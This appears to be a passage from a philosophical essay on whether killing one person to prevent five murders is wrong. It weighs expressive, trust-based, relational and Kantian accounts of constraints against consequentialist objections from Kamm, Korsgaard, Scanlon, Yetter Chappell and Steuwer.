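The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that as people become more inviolable they become less "saveable", because others may do less to save them, and that being saveable also seems to be a mark of high status. Kamm replied that status belongs to people as individuals, so the size of the group should not matter. Someone might give up a valuable jug to keep a large collection of knick-knacks without thinking any single knick-knack very valuable. Voorhoeve was not satisfied, since the number of knick-knacks needed to justify giving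 up the jug still seems to indicate something about what each one is worth.

The five could make a similar complaint against an expressive account, saying that the agent's refusal shows how little they count. The account has a better answer to this than Kamm's. By refusing, the agent sets aside a claim of theirs only if they have a claim to have him kill someone for their sake. But he would be setting aside the sixth person's claim if he killed her.

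### Trust between people who share a community

Preston-Roedder has a different criticism of the appeal to inviolability. Many sets of constraints would make people inviolable to some degree, so the appeal cannot settle which constraints there are. He looks instead at what people must be like for others to live alongside them without fear.

He calls the relevant attitude *civic trust*. Someone who has civic trust in the people around her is willing to be among them even though they could harm her. She relies on their concern or respect for her, rather than on secrecy, force or constant vigilance, to keep them from using what they know about her to hurt her. For example, she will ride a bus with them and does not mind if they notice that she has just withdrawn cash.

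To connect this to constraints, Preston-Roedder imagines a man, Jones, who will do whatever produces the best results, even if that means harming one person to prevent harm to others. Jones's presence may make everyone safer on average, but people would still be unwise to trust him. If someone's healthy organs could save several patients, Jones treats this as a reason to harm her, so she has reason to hide it from him.

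By comparison, police officers may be prepared to chase a violent criminal by car at some risk to bystanders. They treat the possibility that a particular bystander might get hurt purely as a reason against the chase. The bystander therefore loses nothing by telling them where she is, and would be wise to do so.

The agent who would kill the sixth person is like Jones. The agent has learned that her death would stop five murders, and he treats this fact about her as a reason to kill her. If she knew this about him, she would have good reason to hide the fact from him.

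The argument relies on the assumption that people sometimes have good enough reason to pursue their own aims instead of the general good. If everyone always had decisive reason to promote the best outcome, the sixth person would have no reason to hide, and Jones would be perfectly trustworthy. Preston-Roedder accepts that some consequentialists will reject this assumption and remain unconvinced.

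His account is partly expressive because, like Anderson and Pildes, he is concerned with what an agent takes as a reason for what. He says that people show others what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls "recognition respect" when they limit their deliberation in the way civic trust requires. Being worthy of trust does not depend on anyone noticing, so on his account, a secret killing is wrong just as a public one is.

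But the account depends mainly on the agent's character. Jones's fault is that he has cut himself off from everyone around him, whether or not he ever harms any of them. On an expressive account, the wrong lies instead in what he does to a particular victim.

The members of an imagined society have always accepted the risk of being killed to prevent several murders. Preston-Roedder considers milder cases, in which people reasonably endorse the seizure of their property for the general good. He says that by endorsing it they may consent to it, and so create an exception to the constraint. By the same reasoning, the people in the imagined society might have no reason to hide from Jones. A defender of the constraint who thinks that killing the sixth person would be wrong even there cannot explain why by appealing to trust alone.

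Trust also does little to support step 3. Preston-Roedder can explain why the sixth person's consent would matter, since someone who harms only those who agree to it gives nobody reason to hide. But he says in a note that people's authority to *demand* that others keep constraints seems largely independent of his argument, and must rest on other claims about morality. Trust gives everyone in the neighbourhood reason to be wary of a man who would kill one person to save five, but it does little to explain why only the sixth person can say that he owed it to her not to.

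## If contempt is so bad, why not minimise the number of contemptuous acts?

The sixth person can tell the agent that he owed it to her not to kill her. But each of the five can say the same to their own murderer. If killing the sixth person expresses contempt for her or denies her standing, the five murders do the same to their victims. The agent could therefore prevent five contemptuous acts by committing one, and we still need to explain why he may not.

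Scheffler's challenge may even return in a form that is harder to answer. The five murderers might be killing for money or for fun, as if their victims were nothing. The agent would kill reluctantly and to save lives, and at most he would deny that the sixth person's claim binds him. If contempt could be measured, his act would probably be the least contemptuous of the six. So the challenge stands even if one replaces Scheffler's "morally objectionable" with "contemptuous".

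### Valuing people and valuing outcomes

Elizabeth Anderson's theory of rational action offers the best-known answer. It depends on the distinction between *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value something has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Any other value is extrinsic. According to basic forms of consequentialism, only the intrinsic value of outcomes ultimately matters.

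Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics*, holds that we fundamentally value people, and that states of affairs matter only because people matter. For example, a woman hopes that her brother's operation will succeed because she loves him.

According to Anderson, people act rationally when their actions adequately express how it makes sense to value someone. An *expressive reason* is a reason to act in a way that fits how someone should be valued, rather than a reason to bring about a result. Still, expressive reasons often require people to pursue results. If the woman made no effort to get her brother to the hospital, nobody would believe that she loved him. Piper rejects much of what Anderson says about social norms but calls Anderson's critique of consequentialist theories "compelling".

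An example from Bruns helps show the difference, although he uses it to criticise Scheffler's principle of maximising rationality. Chris can give his son either chocolate ice cream or rat poison. He wants his son to think one day that he was a good father, and the ice cream is certain to serve that goal better, since the poison would probably kill the boy. But this is a bizarre reason for choosing the ice cream, which Chris should choose because good fathers do not poison their children.

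Similarly, on Anderson's view contempt is bad because of the people who suffer it. It makes sense to want fewer contemptuous acts, but only because each one wrongs somebody. Suppose a woman owes an old teacher a letter of thanks, but could instead spend the evening persuading five friends to write to their own teachers. That would produce more gratitude overall. But her reason to write is that her teacher helped her, not that the world needs more gratitude, and her friends' letters would leave him unthanked.

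A consequentialist could agree that people deserve respect, and then count respectful acts among the good consequences and contemptuous acts among the bad ones. This hybrid view would combine an expressive account of value with a consequentialist account of what to do. Anyone who accepted it would think the agent should kill the sixth person.

Anderson's view that people take priority over states of affairs suggests a reply, reconstructed here. The hybrid theorist must explain why a contemptuous act is bad. If he says that the victim deserves better, he is appealing to a reason she gives the people who deal with her to treat *her* with respect, not a reason to make respectful acts more common. If he says instead that contemptuous acts are simply bad in themselves, as pain might be, he has given up the expressive half of his theory.

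This seems a good reply to someone who wants to minimise contempt, but another opponent need not mention contempt. He would kill the sixth person to save the five, because he thinks that anybody who properly valued all six would save as many as possible. He agrees that people come first, so Anderson's starting point does not refute him.

### Korsgaard on the victim's complaint

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, argues for a similar reversal. She thinks many critics of utilitarianism have unwittingly kept its central assumption, that "the business of morality is to bring something about". She dislikes even the term "side constraint", because it suggests that morality consists mainly of pursuing goals, with a few restrictions on how to pursue them. In her view, morality is about how people should relate to one another.

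She shows where this assumption leads by imagining a theory on which only promise-keeping has value and everyone has reason to promote it. Someone who believed this theory would not always keep her promises, because she would have to break one if that got five other people to keep theirs. The puzzle about contempt has the same structure. It arises for any kind of conduct, however admirable, that a theorist treats as something everyone has reason to promote.

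One possible reply is to deny that values add up across people. Korsgaard believes that everything good is good *for* somebody. Your happiness is good for you and your neighbour's is good for her, but "the sum of these two values is not good for anyone". So five violations need not be worse than one, since nobody suffers all five.

She sees that this is not enough, and explains why with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim, a visitor to a South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers to release nineteen of the captives if Jim will shoot one. If values can't be added together, and the badness of a killing lies in what the victim suffers, it makes no difference whether Jim or a soldier fires the shot, so Jim might as well toss a coin. But most people think that if Jim would do no good by shooting the man, he certainly should not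 shoot him.

In a later book, *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel concluded that such reasons must be agent-relative. Jim has a special reason not to kill because the killing would be *his*. Korsgaard objects that this leaves out the victim. Suppose you have a reason to climb Kilimanjaro that is a reason only for you. If you stay at home, other people may think you irrational, but they have no grounds for complaint. If the agent's reason not to kill the sixth person were like this, she could notice that he was ignoring it, but it would be none of her business, which is plainly false.

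Korsgaard concludes that the agent and the victim share the reason. The victim can ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", and the agent will realise that he would resent it as well as dislike it, because he would be used as a mere means. Following Kant, Korsgaard understands this as being treated in a way to which one could not possibly consent. The agent cannot give up his own claim against such treatment, so he has to respect his victim's claim too.

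This argument starts from something most people accept, the victim's right to complain, so it is more than a refusal to count. It also fits with standing, since others must answer to a person who has it. But the argument probably proves less than Korsgaard thinks. Leopold's reason to pay his debt is agent-relative in form, because it concerns his own debts and not how many debts people pay, yet Stanley can still complain if Leopold doesn't pay. So the Kilimanjaro comparison shows that the agent's reason is not a private matter, but a defender of constraints can accept this and still call the reason agent-relative.

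Korsgaard thinks a great deal depends on what the captives want, and she does not conclude that Jim must refuse. If the oldest asks Jim to shoot him and forgives him in advance, then roughly speaking Jim would not be using him as a mere means. If the captives are pacifists who would rather die than have an innocent man commit violence for them, refusing becomes more attractive. Jim might shoot one of them anyway, but there would be something paternalistic about it.

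The sixth person has a stronger complaint than any of Jim's captives, because she will live if the agent leaves her alone. But Korsgaard also holds that people in desperate need have a claim on others' help, and the five are in desperate need. Even if their claims do not combine into a stronger one, Korsgaard still has to explain why the sixth person's complaint should defeat the complaint of any one of the five.

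### Is the answer argued for or assumed?

The slogan that expression is not a quantity to be minimised combines two claims. One is that a person's reason to respect somebody is not a reason to increase the amount of respect in the world. Anderson and Korsgaard both argue for this, and cases like the letter to the teacher make it hard to deny. It doesn't imply that nobody should count contemptuous acts or try to reduce them. A head teacher who runs a campaign against bullying hopes to do that. But if a pupil asked her why he shouldn't bully a classmate, she would talk about the classmate rather than the school's bullying figures.

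The slogan also suggests, without support from the argument so far, that respect for the one comes first when it conflicts with saving five others. If her friends' lives depended on how the woman spent her evening, she should obviously leave her teacher unthanked. To treat the sixth person's claim differently, an expressive theorist must appeal to how serious killing is, or to the difference between killing people and failing to rescue them. The point about counting does not show that respect for the one comes first, so anyone who relies on the slogan is assuming an answer to the main question in the five-murders case.

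Some philosophers would support the expressive theorist by arguing that consequentialists cannot accommodate constraints. Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, argues that constraints cannot fit into a theory that grounds all reasons for action in value, so if there are constraints, every such theory is false. But someone who is confident that all reasons come from value can accept this incompatibility and conclude instead that there are no constraints.

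Howard, however, argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that a consequentialist can consistently accept constraints while holding that value is the same for everybody. He calls his view "de se consequentialism" ("de se" describes thoughts about oneself as oneself). If he is right, one can accept the constraint without accepting an expressive theory of action. An expressive theorist could still claim to explain better why the sixth person, in particular, has a complaint.

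### Rational refusal and fitting refusal

Bruns argues that most defenders of constraints have answered only the charge of irrationality and have neglected the value paradox. He understands the irrationality charge as a conflict between the agent's reasons not to commit violations and her reasons to prevent them, where there seems to be more reason to prevent five violations than to avoid committing one.

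Suppose an agent could prevent five murders by killing a sixth person. An expressive theorist can reasonably reply that the agent's reason not to kill her comes from her, and is not simply one-fifth of his reason to stop the murders. No rule of rationality requires him to treat the two reasons as amounts of the same thing.

A bolder defender might deny that people have any reason to prevent others' violations. Bruns discusses the philosopher Ulrike Heuer, who holds that people have reason not to violate rights but no reason to prevent violations as such. But she accepts that there are other reasons to prevent what would happen to the victims. Bruns thinks this brings the conflict back, because a reason to prevent a violation is always also a reason to prevent somebody's mistreatment. The same is true of contempt, since people who stop a murder are trying to protect the victim rather than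 improve the murderer's attitude.

The value paradox, which concerns whether refusing is morally fitting, is harder to answer. Five people are about to die, and the agent is apparently worrying about what his action would express. His priorities seem wrong, like those of someone who lets five people drown because it would be rude to interrupt a conversation.

That description is unfair, because a respectful agent need not think about expression at all. He thinks about the sixth person and finds that he cannot do this to her. The theorist uses "contempt" to describe what the agent would have shown by going ahead. Bruns doubts that anyone can solve the value paradox by giving special importance to what the agent does. This reply partly answers that doubt, because the agent's attention is on her and not on himself.

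But he could equally well think about one of the five. The reply shows that he can refuse without being self-absorbed, but not that refusing is a fitting response to five people's deaths. Bruns tries to show this by giving people's moral standing priority over what happens to them. An expressive theorist could do the same, but would then be relying on a theory of status to explain why standing matters so much.

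### What should an onlooker hope for?

Yetter Chappell tests constraints by asking what everybody else should want the agent to do. A constraint can matter, argues Yetter Chappell (2022), in *Preference and Prevention*, only if people should generally want others to respect it. In *The Cost of Constraints* he compares four outcomes:

- **Five Killings:** The agent does nothing, and the five murders go ahead.
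- **One Killing to Prevent Five:** The agent kills the sixth person, and the five survive.
- **Six Killings (Failed Prevention):** The agent kills the sixth person to save the five, but the five murders go ahead anyway.
- **Six Killings:** The agent murders the sixth person for fun, and the five murders go ahead as well.

He writes ">" for "is preferable to", "≥" for "is at least as preferable as", and ">>" for "is vastly preferable to". An outcome is *vastly* preferable if the gap is bigger than the difference that one additional murder usually makes. He argues that deontologists are committed to this ranking:

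*Five Killings > One Killing to Prevent Five >> Six Killings (Failed Prevention) ≥ Six Killings*

The first comparison follows from the assumption that both the agent and bystanders should prefer that people not act wrongly.

Simple arithmetic shows the inconsistency. Five Killings and Six Killings differ by a single murder, so let the difference between them be 1. The three gaps in the ranking must then add up to 1. But the first gap is greater than 0, the middle gap is greater than 1, and the third is at least 0, so the total is greater than 1. Deontologists must therefore reject at least one of these assumptions, and Yetter Chappell thinks they will have to say that it doesn't matter very much whether the attempted rescue succeeds.

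The philosopher Kieran Setiya, whom Yetter Chappell quotes, accepts that Five Killings is preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five. Setiya reasons that once five people will die unless someone wrongly kills a sixth, "the damage has been done", and killing the sixth only makes things worse. Yetter Chappell replies that if the damage had been done by then, saving the five in this way would achieve little, which he finds unacceptable.

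An expressive theorist should probably not follow Setiya, because nobody who valued the five could regard their survival as a minor gain. It would be better to reject the first comparison and say that onlookers may prefer One Killing to Prevent Five, even though the agent may not bring it about.

In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), Yetter Chappell tries to show how odd this would be. He imagines Ard, a deontologist who watches a man hesitate on a footbridge above a runaway trolley and shouts, "Push! Push! Push!" When the man tells Ard to do it himself, Ard answers that killing would be wrong. Ard admits that it would be wrong for the man too, but says that is no concern of his. A second deontologist, Anders, wants nobody to push anyone and might tackle anyone who tried. Yetter Chappell thinks that both are misguided but that Anders is more principled.

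Ard is disturbing largely because he shouts. By urging someone to push the potential victim, he joins in treating that person as an object to throw in front of a trolley. An expressive theorist can condemn this without condemning the preference behind it. Yetter Chappell anticipates part of this reply, and suggests imagining that Ard shouts involuntarily because he so badly wants the five to live. But then he seems much less objectionable, like a man who is overcome by a terrible situation and knows he should have kept quiet.

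A reader of the post suggested a case that separates preferences from contempt even more clearly. Six people each want to kill someone for fun. If one particular killer succeeds, he will unintentionally cause the other five to fail. An impartial bystander would presumably prefer that he succeed, although his act is thoroughly contemptuous. Yetter Chappell agreed that this seemed intuitive, but said he did not immediately see how to reconcile it with his intuitions about other cases. So people can prefer that an act occur without thinking it wrongs its victim any less.

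In *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, Yetter Chappell (2026) turns that concession into a new objection. Suppose a newspaper headline reports that someone has really faced the footbridge choice, and you have not yet read what the person did. He claims that a decent reader would hope the agent killed the one and saved the five. If so, he argues, people have reason to work together to get what they hope for, for instance by teaching children consequentialism, provided the children could follow it competently. He concludes that either consequentialism is true, or morality is "lamentable" and well-meaning people should coordinate against it.

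He is probably right about what most readers would hope for. But an expressive theorist can deny that such hopes determine what the agent owes the person on the bridge. A whole town might hope that Leopold gives the 50,000 francs to the hospital, but Stanley could still demand his money. The theorist must accept that respecting someone's claim can be a misfortune for everyone else, and with five lives at stake this is a serious drawback.

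Yetter Chappell also argues that people who do not yet know their circumstances have reason to waive any such rights in advance, provided others do the same, since each could expect to be better off. An expressive theorist can agree that an actual waiver would change the case. If the sixth person had freely agreed to the arrangement and still stood by it, the agent would not be ignoring her claim, just as Jim would not be ignoring the claim of a captive who volunteered to be shot. But if she has never agreed, the agent cannot justify killing her by telling her that she had good reason to agree.

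## Does someone who kills one to save five really show contempt?

Suppose the agent kills the sixth person without her consent to save the other five. He would gladly have died in her place, and afterwards he thinks about her more often than about the people he saved. If expressing contempt means acting on a contemptuous attitude, he hasn't expressed any, because he valued all six people equally and killed her only out of concern for the five.

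### An agent who grieves for the one

*One-by-One* (Steuwer 2020) sets out an argument of Yetter Chappell's that would strengthen the killer's defence. Critics complain that utilitarianism treats people like cups, which matter only because of what one can pour into them. Yetter Chappell replies that utilitarians can avoid this by having the right attitudes. Someone who has to give up one of two banknotes should be indifferent between them, but someone who can save only one of two people should feel torn and regret the loss of the other, because each of them matters for their own sake. Yetter Chappell thinks that a person who feels this conflict and regret has done enough to respect people as separate individuals. If so, the grieving killer seems to have respected the sixth person.

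Steuwer answers that people can feel torn about works of art too. It may be fine to sacrifice a painting by Monet to save five equally great ones by Magritte, and still make sense to regret losing the Monet. But unlike paintings, people can make claims on others, so whether someone has respected a person depends on what he did to her as well as on how he felt about it.

Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, draws a distinction that fits the grieving killer well. *Appraisal respect* is a favourable judgement of how well someone does something. It comes in degrees, so a philosopher who keeps committing an elementary fallacy will get less of it from his colleagues. *Recognition respect* means acknowledging people's authority over their own lives and actions, and it is all-or-nothing because nobody is an agent only some of the time. Like Leopold with Stanley,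 the killer may admire the sixth person and still fail to acknowledge her authority over her own life.

An expressive theorist should therefore probably concede that the killer feels no contempt, and argue that his act denies his victim's standing whatever he feels. The usual argument for this appeals to the act's public meaning. In Anderson and Pildes's example, a hotel guest insults another man by handing him his car keys, although the guest means no harm.

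But the guest insulted the man because he had not looked properly. If someone had pointed out the man's suit and briefcase, the guest would have kept his keys and apologised. The killer knows that the sixth person refuses, has thought hard about her refusal, and would do the same again. If he has denied her standing, it was not through inattention like the guest's.

It is also unclear how other people would interpret the killing. Some would see a man who used a woman as a tool, and others a man who faced a terrible choice and made it bravely. Anderson and Pildes would tell them to look more closely at their own practices, but these support both interpretations. Doctors do not take blood from an unwilling donor, even when several patients need it. Yet societies that forbid this have also conscripted unwilling young men and sent them to die for everybody else. The appeal to public meaning shows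 that a well-meaning person can deny someone's standing, but it doesn't yet show that this killer does.

### Who or what expresses it?

The conclusion may depend on whether the agent, the people who approve of minimising violations, or the permission itself expresses the disrespect. *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* treats the first two possibilities as raising the same problem. That seems right if the disrespect lies in a principle, because the agent acts on the principle and the approvers endorse it.

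Still, someone can kill without approving of the killing, or approve of such killings without committing one. Suppose the agent believes that killing the sixth person is wrong, but kills her because he cannot bear to let the five die. He does not approve of what he does, and he would tell her that she has every right to object. Now suppose that a lecturer argues every year that such killings are permissible, but never hurts anyone. If approval were enough to express the disrespect, it would be hard to say whom she disrespects. She has no particular victim in mind, and her principle would allow people to kill her too. Her students may find her view mistaken, or even chilling, but it would be odd to accuse her of contempt for everyone, including herself.

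Approval looks more like an insult when it is aimed at somebody. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, a bystander named Ard shouts "Push!", urging someone to kill a particular man. But what is wrong with his shouting depends on what is wrong with pushing. If the disrespect came mainly from those who approve, it might explain why people should not approve of violations that prevent other violations, but not why they should not commit them.

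A passage by the philosopher Warren Quinn suggests what the permission itself could express. *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference* (Burri 2016) quotes it in defending Kamm. Quinn held that a person's body and mind make him what he is, so he should have "primary say over what may be done to them". Quinn wrote that a morality that let others kill him whenever this was collectively best would picture him as "a cell in the collective whole".

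Permissions have implications, even though morality cannot literally picture anybody. If the agent may kill the sixth person against her will, then her refusal does not settle what he may do with her body. This claim about her authority is either true or false, and if it is true, nobody has insulted her, just as nobody insults her if she turns out not to own her house. So a permission can imply that she has less authority than she thought without expressing disrespect for her.

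Quinn's remark is more useful as a description of the agent. Whatever he feels, and whether or not he thinks he is doing wrong, he acts as though her refusal did not settle the matter. This is the most plausible reading of the expressive theorist's claim that he denies her standing.

### Scanlon on meaning and permissibility

T. M. Scanlon doubts that wrong acts are usually wrong because of what they express. His *Moral Dimensions* (2008) separates an act's permissibility from its meaning. Gibbard's review, *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the difference with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but his reason shows that he cares nothing for the man.

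In Scanlon's special sense, the "meaning" of an action is the significance, for the agent and for others, of the agent's willingness to do it for his particular reasons (Lillehammer 2010, *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*). Whether an act is permissible is a question for someone deciding what to do, while someone assessing how the agent decided asks whether he took the right considerations into account. If a man breaks a promise for selfish reasons, the act is normally wrong because he promised, and his selfishness is grounds for a separate criticism of how he decided.

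The grieving killer is nearly the reverse of the tyrant. His reasons reflect well on him, but most people who believe in constraints think he acted impermissibly. Scanlon distinguishes two ways of treating someone as an end. One is to take the fact that she is an end as a reason to treat her in some ways and not in others. The killer may do this, since he would never have hurt his victim for money. The other is to treat her only in ways that she "could not reasonably refuse to authorize". If the killer fails at all, he fails this second requirement, which does not concern what he expresses.

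In an earlier paper, *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon argues that killing one person to use his organs for others is impermissible because the benefit does not justify an exception to the prohibition against killing, not because of the agent's intention. On this view, the expressive theorist has the explanation backwards, because people first judge that saving five lives does not justify an exception and then conclude from this that someone who kills the one anyway has not taken his victim seriously enough.

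Scanlon does allow an agent's reasons to affect permissibility in some cases. They can matter because they help predict what the agent will do next. They can also matter because the agent presents himself as having certain reasons, as when someone pretends to worry about a rich relative's health in the hope of an inheritance. In a related case, the relative is generous only because he believes the concern is real. Scanlon explains the wrong in both cases by a more basic requirement not to mislead people or take advantage of their mistakes, and someone who kills one to save five misleads nobody.

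Scanlon's treatment of discrimination looks more promising for an expressive account, because he says that racial discrimination can insult people by expressing the view that they are "inferior or socially unacceptable". But he thinks it crucial that many people share this view, so that its targets lose access to important goods and opportunities. *Widespread Discrimination* (2008), a post on Yetter Chappell's blog, draws on a draft of Scanlon's book to make a similar point. Its author had objected to discrimination for ignoring people's individuality, but came to think he had overlooked the greater harm of widespread exclusion. The sixth person, however, does not belong to a group that others exclude, and the agent chooses her because her death happens to be useful.

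Scanlon's discussion of threats comes closer. An employer tells an employee that he will dismiss her unless she has sex with him. The threat is wrong even if he has independent grounds for dismissing her, and one of Scanlon's explanations is that it leaves her "unjustifiably subject to the agent's control". The sixth person could make the same complaint, but it is about control, and she could make it without mentioning expression.

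Lillehammer thinks Scanlon underestimates how much an agent's reasons matter. He imagines someone who tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent contest threw you out in the first round and turned away in disgust. The story is true, it would have come out eventually, and you would have admitted it if anyone had asked. The speaker tells it only to humiliate you. Lillehammer argues that the speaker's reason makes this wrong, and that no more basic explanation is needed. It would still be wrong if you had grown so used to the speaker's bullying that you no longer minded.

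Scanlon resists such conclusions partly because he thinks questions of permissibility apply only to options an agent can choose between, and that people cannot choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer replies that a bully who sees his own amusement and teaching someone a lesson as equally good reasons to humiliate her can surely choose between those reasons. Pruss (2020), in *reasons as construals*, objects that the argument comes close to equivocating on the phrase "reasons I take myself to have". He also presents Scanlon's claim as covering only *non-expressive* actions, in which case Scanlon could still agree that a deliberate insult is wrong because of what it expresses.

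Lillehammer's example is convincing, but it does not help much with the five-murders case. The speaker might have done nothing wrong if he had told the same story to stop you from entering another rigged contest. But believers in constraints think it is wrong to kill the sixth person even if the killer has no bad motive.

### Does the act express disrespect only because it is wrong?

Scanlon's explanation of the organ case suggests that the expressive account may be circular. Suppose someone asks why killing the sixth person denies her standing, when a surgeon who cuts open a consenting patient doesn't deny anyone's standing. The theorist may answer that the sixth person has a right that the agent not kill her, even to save five others. But that right is just the constraint that the account is supposed to explain. If the killing is disrespectful because it breaks the constraint, the disrespect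 cannot explain why the constraint exists.

In one of his notes, Lippert-Rasmussen constructs an argument for rights that has this fault. Its first premise is that only a morality with rights recognises the value of inviolability. Its second is that if only one morality recognises that value, that morality is true. It concludes that there are rights. He sees no reason to accept the second premise unless one already believes the conclusion. Replacing "recognises the value of inviolability" with "expresses respect for persons" would not improve the argument.

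The best reply is to first describe what the agent does in terms that a consequentialist can also accept, before deciding whether he may do it. He knows that the victim refuses, uses her death as his means of saving other people, and decides the matter himself. The expressive theorist then adds Quinn's claim that people have primary say over what others do to their bodies. This is a moral claim, but it is not yet the constraint, because it does not mention preventing other violations. It also has independent support, since it explains why doctors need consent and why a kidnapper wrongs his prisoner even if he feeds him well. Someone who overrides the victim's refusal acts as though she lacked this say, and in that sense denies her standing. The wrongness of the act would then depend on this denial, which in turn depends on her authority over her body.

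This reply avoids the circularity at the start of the argument but faces a problem at the end. Quinn writes that a person has *primary* say, and Humphries describes the authority that recognition respect acknowledges as *prima facie*, meaning it holds unless something defeats it. A careful consequentialist can accept both claims and say that the sixth person's refusal would defeat almost any reason for touching her, but that saving five lives is one of the few reasons strong enough to defeat her refusal. On this view, the agent would override her authority without denying that she had it.

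Burri's position leaves room for this. Following Kamm, she accepts that people matter both because they can suffer and because they can govern their own lives, and that these two considerations can conflict. When a killer has aimed a trolley at five people, she thinks it more important to leave a massive man the final say over his own body than to have four more people survive. But she allows that saving more lives may matter more in other cases.

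To call the killing a denial, then, the theorist has to show that the sixth person's authority is *final* when five lives are at stake, and showing that would already show that the killing is wrong. He might try to distinguish denying a claim from overriding it by whether amends are possible afterwards. The friend who missed a lunch can apologise and arrange another one, but the killer can never make amends to the sixth person. Yet many people think it permissible to divert a trolley onto one person, and the fact that this person could never receive an apology does not change their minds.

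So the account can explain without circularity why the killing wrongs her unless something justifies it, but not why saving five people fails to justify it. A theorist might claim only that killing someone in defiance of a constraint adds an insult to a wrong that has some other source. That seems defensible, but it gives up the idea that the constraint holds because of what the killer expresses.

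### What does refusing express about the five?

The five can object that the agent could have saved them and chose not to. If killing the sixth person expresses a low view of her, then refusing to kill her may express a low view of five people.

Burri answers a version of this charge on Kamm's behalf. A rule against pushing the massive man condemns the only act that would save the five, but it does not endorse their murder, just as a rule against cheating in an exam does not imply that there was nothing wrong with failing to study for it. The comparison shows that the five keep their claims against the murderer, but this may not comfort them much. Their complaint was that the agent did not think saving them was worth taking one life, not that he approved of murder.

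Michael Otsuka, whose criticism Burri discusses, makes a stronger case for saving the five. He suggests that sovereignty over one's own body includes a rule that others must keep off, the authority to enforce that rule, and other people's authority to enforce it on one's behalf. If nobody may use a bystander to defend the five, their rights are less enforceable than they could be. Otsuka gives slightly more weight to inviolability than to enforceability, so he thinks that killing one bystander to protect one other person would leave everyone less sovereign overall. But he seems to think that killing one to protect several would leave everyone more sovereign, in which case refusing to kill would take people's sovereignty too lightly.

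Burri agrees that sovereignty includes enforcement, but argues that it does not include a right to use innocent third parties. A comparison with countries makes this plausible. A country is sovereign partly because it may drive out an invading army, but few people would call it less sovereign because it may not force its neighbour's citizens to help. If this is right, someone who refuses to kill the one denies the five nothing they had a right to.

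An expressive theorist may add that failing to rescue people need not express the same thing as using someone. Some failures to rescue do show contempt. If the agent could stop the murders by ringing the police and doesn't bother, he shows the five as much disregard as anyone could. Steuwer similarly notes that a driver might fail to stop for a child in trouble because he hates children. But what a refusal expresses depends heavily on the reason for it, and here the agent refuses because he could help the five only by killing somebody else.

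But if the agent can appeal to his reasons when he refuses to kill, it is unfair to stop him from appealing to them when he kills. Whether we judge by motive or by public meaning, we cannot condemn only the killer if we apply the same standard to both choices. Someone who kills with grief and someone who refuses out of conscience both have motives that show no disrespect to anyone. The public meaning of either choice may still be disrespectful, since some onlookers will be as shocked by five preventable deaths as others are by the killing.

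One difference remains that does not depend on motive or public opinion. The killer's plan fails unless the sixth person dies, whereas the refuser does not need anything to happen to the five and would be delighted if they all escaped. Steuwer makes a related point about deliberately hurting a child to get something from an adult. If the child cries out in pain, that only means the method is working, so the child's objection to the treatment has become part of the reason for it.

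This asymmetry is real, and it helps explain how not rescuing someone differs from using someone. The sixth person can complain that the agent made her death serve his purpose, and none of the five can. It doesn't follow that her complaint outweighs theirs, since a consequentialist can agree that only she has been used and still think that five deaths matter more. The asymmetry mainly shows that the two choices differ in what the agent *does* to people, and an account of constraints might do better to start from that difference.

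### Steuwer's relational account

Steuwer introduces his account with a pair of cases adapted from Nagel. In the first, you are driving a badly injured stranger to hospital when your car breaks down. An old woman in a nearby house gets scared and locks herself in a room with her car keys, leaving her grandchild outside. You could get her to come out by twisting the child's arm, but it seems that you may not. In the second case, your car is running well, and as you pass the house you see the woman about to twist the child's arm herself. It seems that you may drive on, because the stranger's pain is far worse than the child's will be. The child's injury is the same in both cases, but you would inflict it only in the first.

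Steuwer concludes that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, which he connects with each person's responsibility for their own life. Unlike someone who merely lets harm happen to another person, someone who harms her decides how her life and body are to be used, and so commandeers her life.

Steuwer then asks what complaint each of the six people could make to the agent. The person he would kill to save the five can complain that he would kill her. The five can complain about being killed only to the people trying to kill them. Their complaint against the agent is that he did not save them, which is serious but less serious than hers, so he should act on hers. Steuwer thinks this answers the charge that constraints are self-indulgent, because the agent is attending to his relation with his victim, not to his own moral purity.

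The argument works only if five weaker complaints do not add up to more than one stronger complaint. Steuwer is generally sceptical of adding up claims across people. When he discusses duties to one's own earlier victims, he argues that one owes such a duty to each of them separately, and should therefore compare complaints in pairs. Readers who think that weaker complaints can together outweigh a stronger one will reject the argument at this step.

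Steuwer also has to deal with Kamm's bomber, who can save his own five victims only by killing a sixth person. All six seem to have the same complaint, since he would be the killer of each. Steuwer replies that the bomber has already planted the bomb and must now choose between killing one person and letting five die. Similarly, a woman who has stabbed someone and is wondering whether to give first aid is letting her victim die, not stabbing him again. The bomber does owe the five special help, just as someone who wrongly sprains a stranger's ankle ought to drive her to hospital. But special duties do not override other people's claims. For example, a man who administers a waiting list for kidneys may not move his wife to the top. A bomber who asks how many people he will have killed by the end of the day is keeping a "scorecard" of his own moral record.

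An expressive account can reach the same verdict more quickly. On Anderson and Pildes's view of expressive wrongs, the bomber expressed contempt for the five when he planted the bomb, whether or not it goes off. If he kills a sixth person to stop it, the number of people he has treated with contempt rises to six instead of falling to one. The same is true when someone else has already tied five people to the track and started the trolley. This removes any temptation to kill in order to reduce the amount of contempt in such cases, but nearly everyone who is tempted to kill the sixth person wants to prevent five deaths.

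Expression could also help with a doubt about Steuwer's ranking of the complaints, but only if killing the sixth person really insults her. She loses her life if the agent kills her, and each of the five loses as much if he does not save them, so a sceptic may ask why it should matter to any of them how they die. The theorist could reply that people mind insults apart from any harm that comes with them, so the sixth person has an insult to complain of as well as a death. But in the case of the grieving killer, it is hard to show that he insulted her without first showing that he wronged her.

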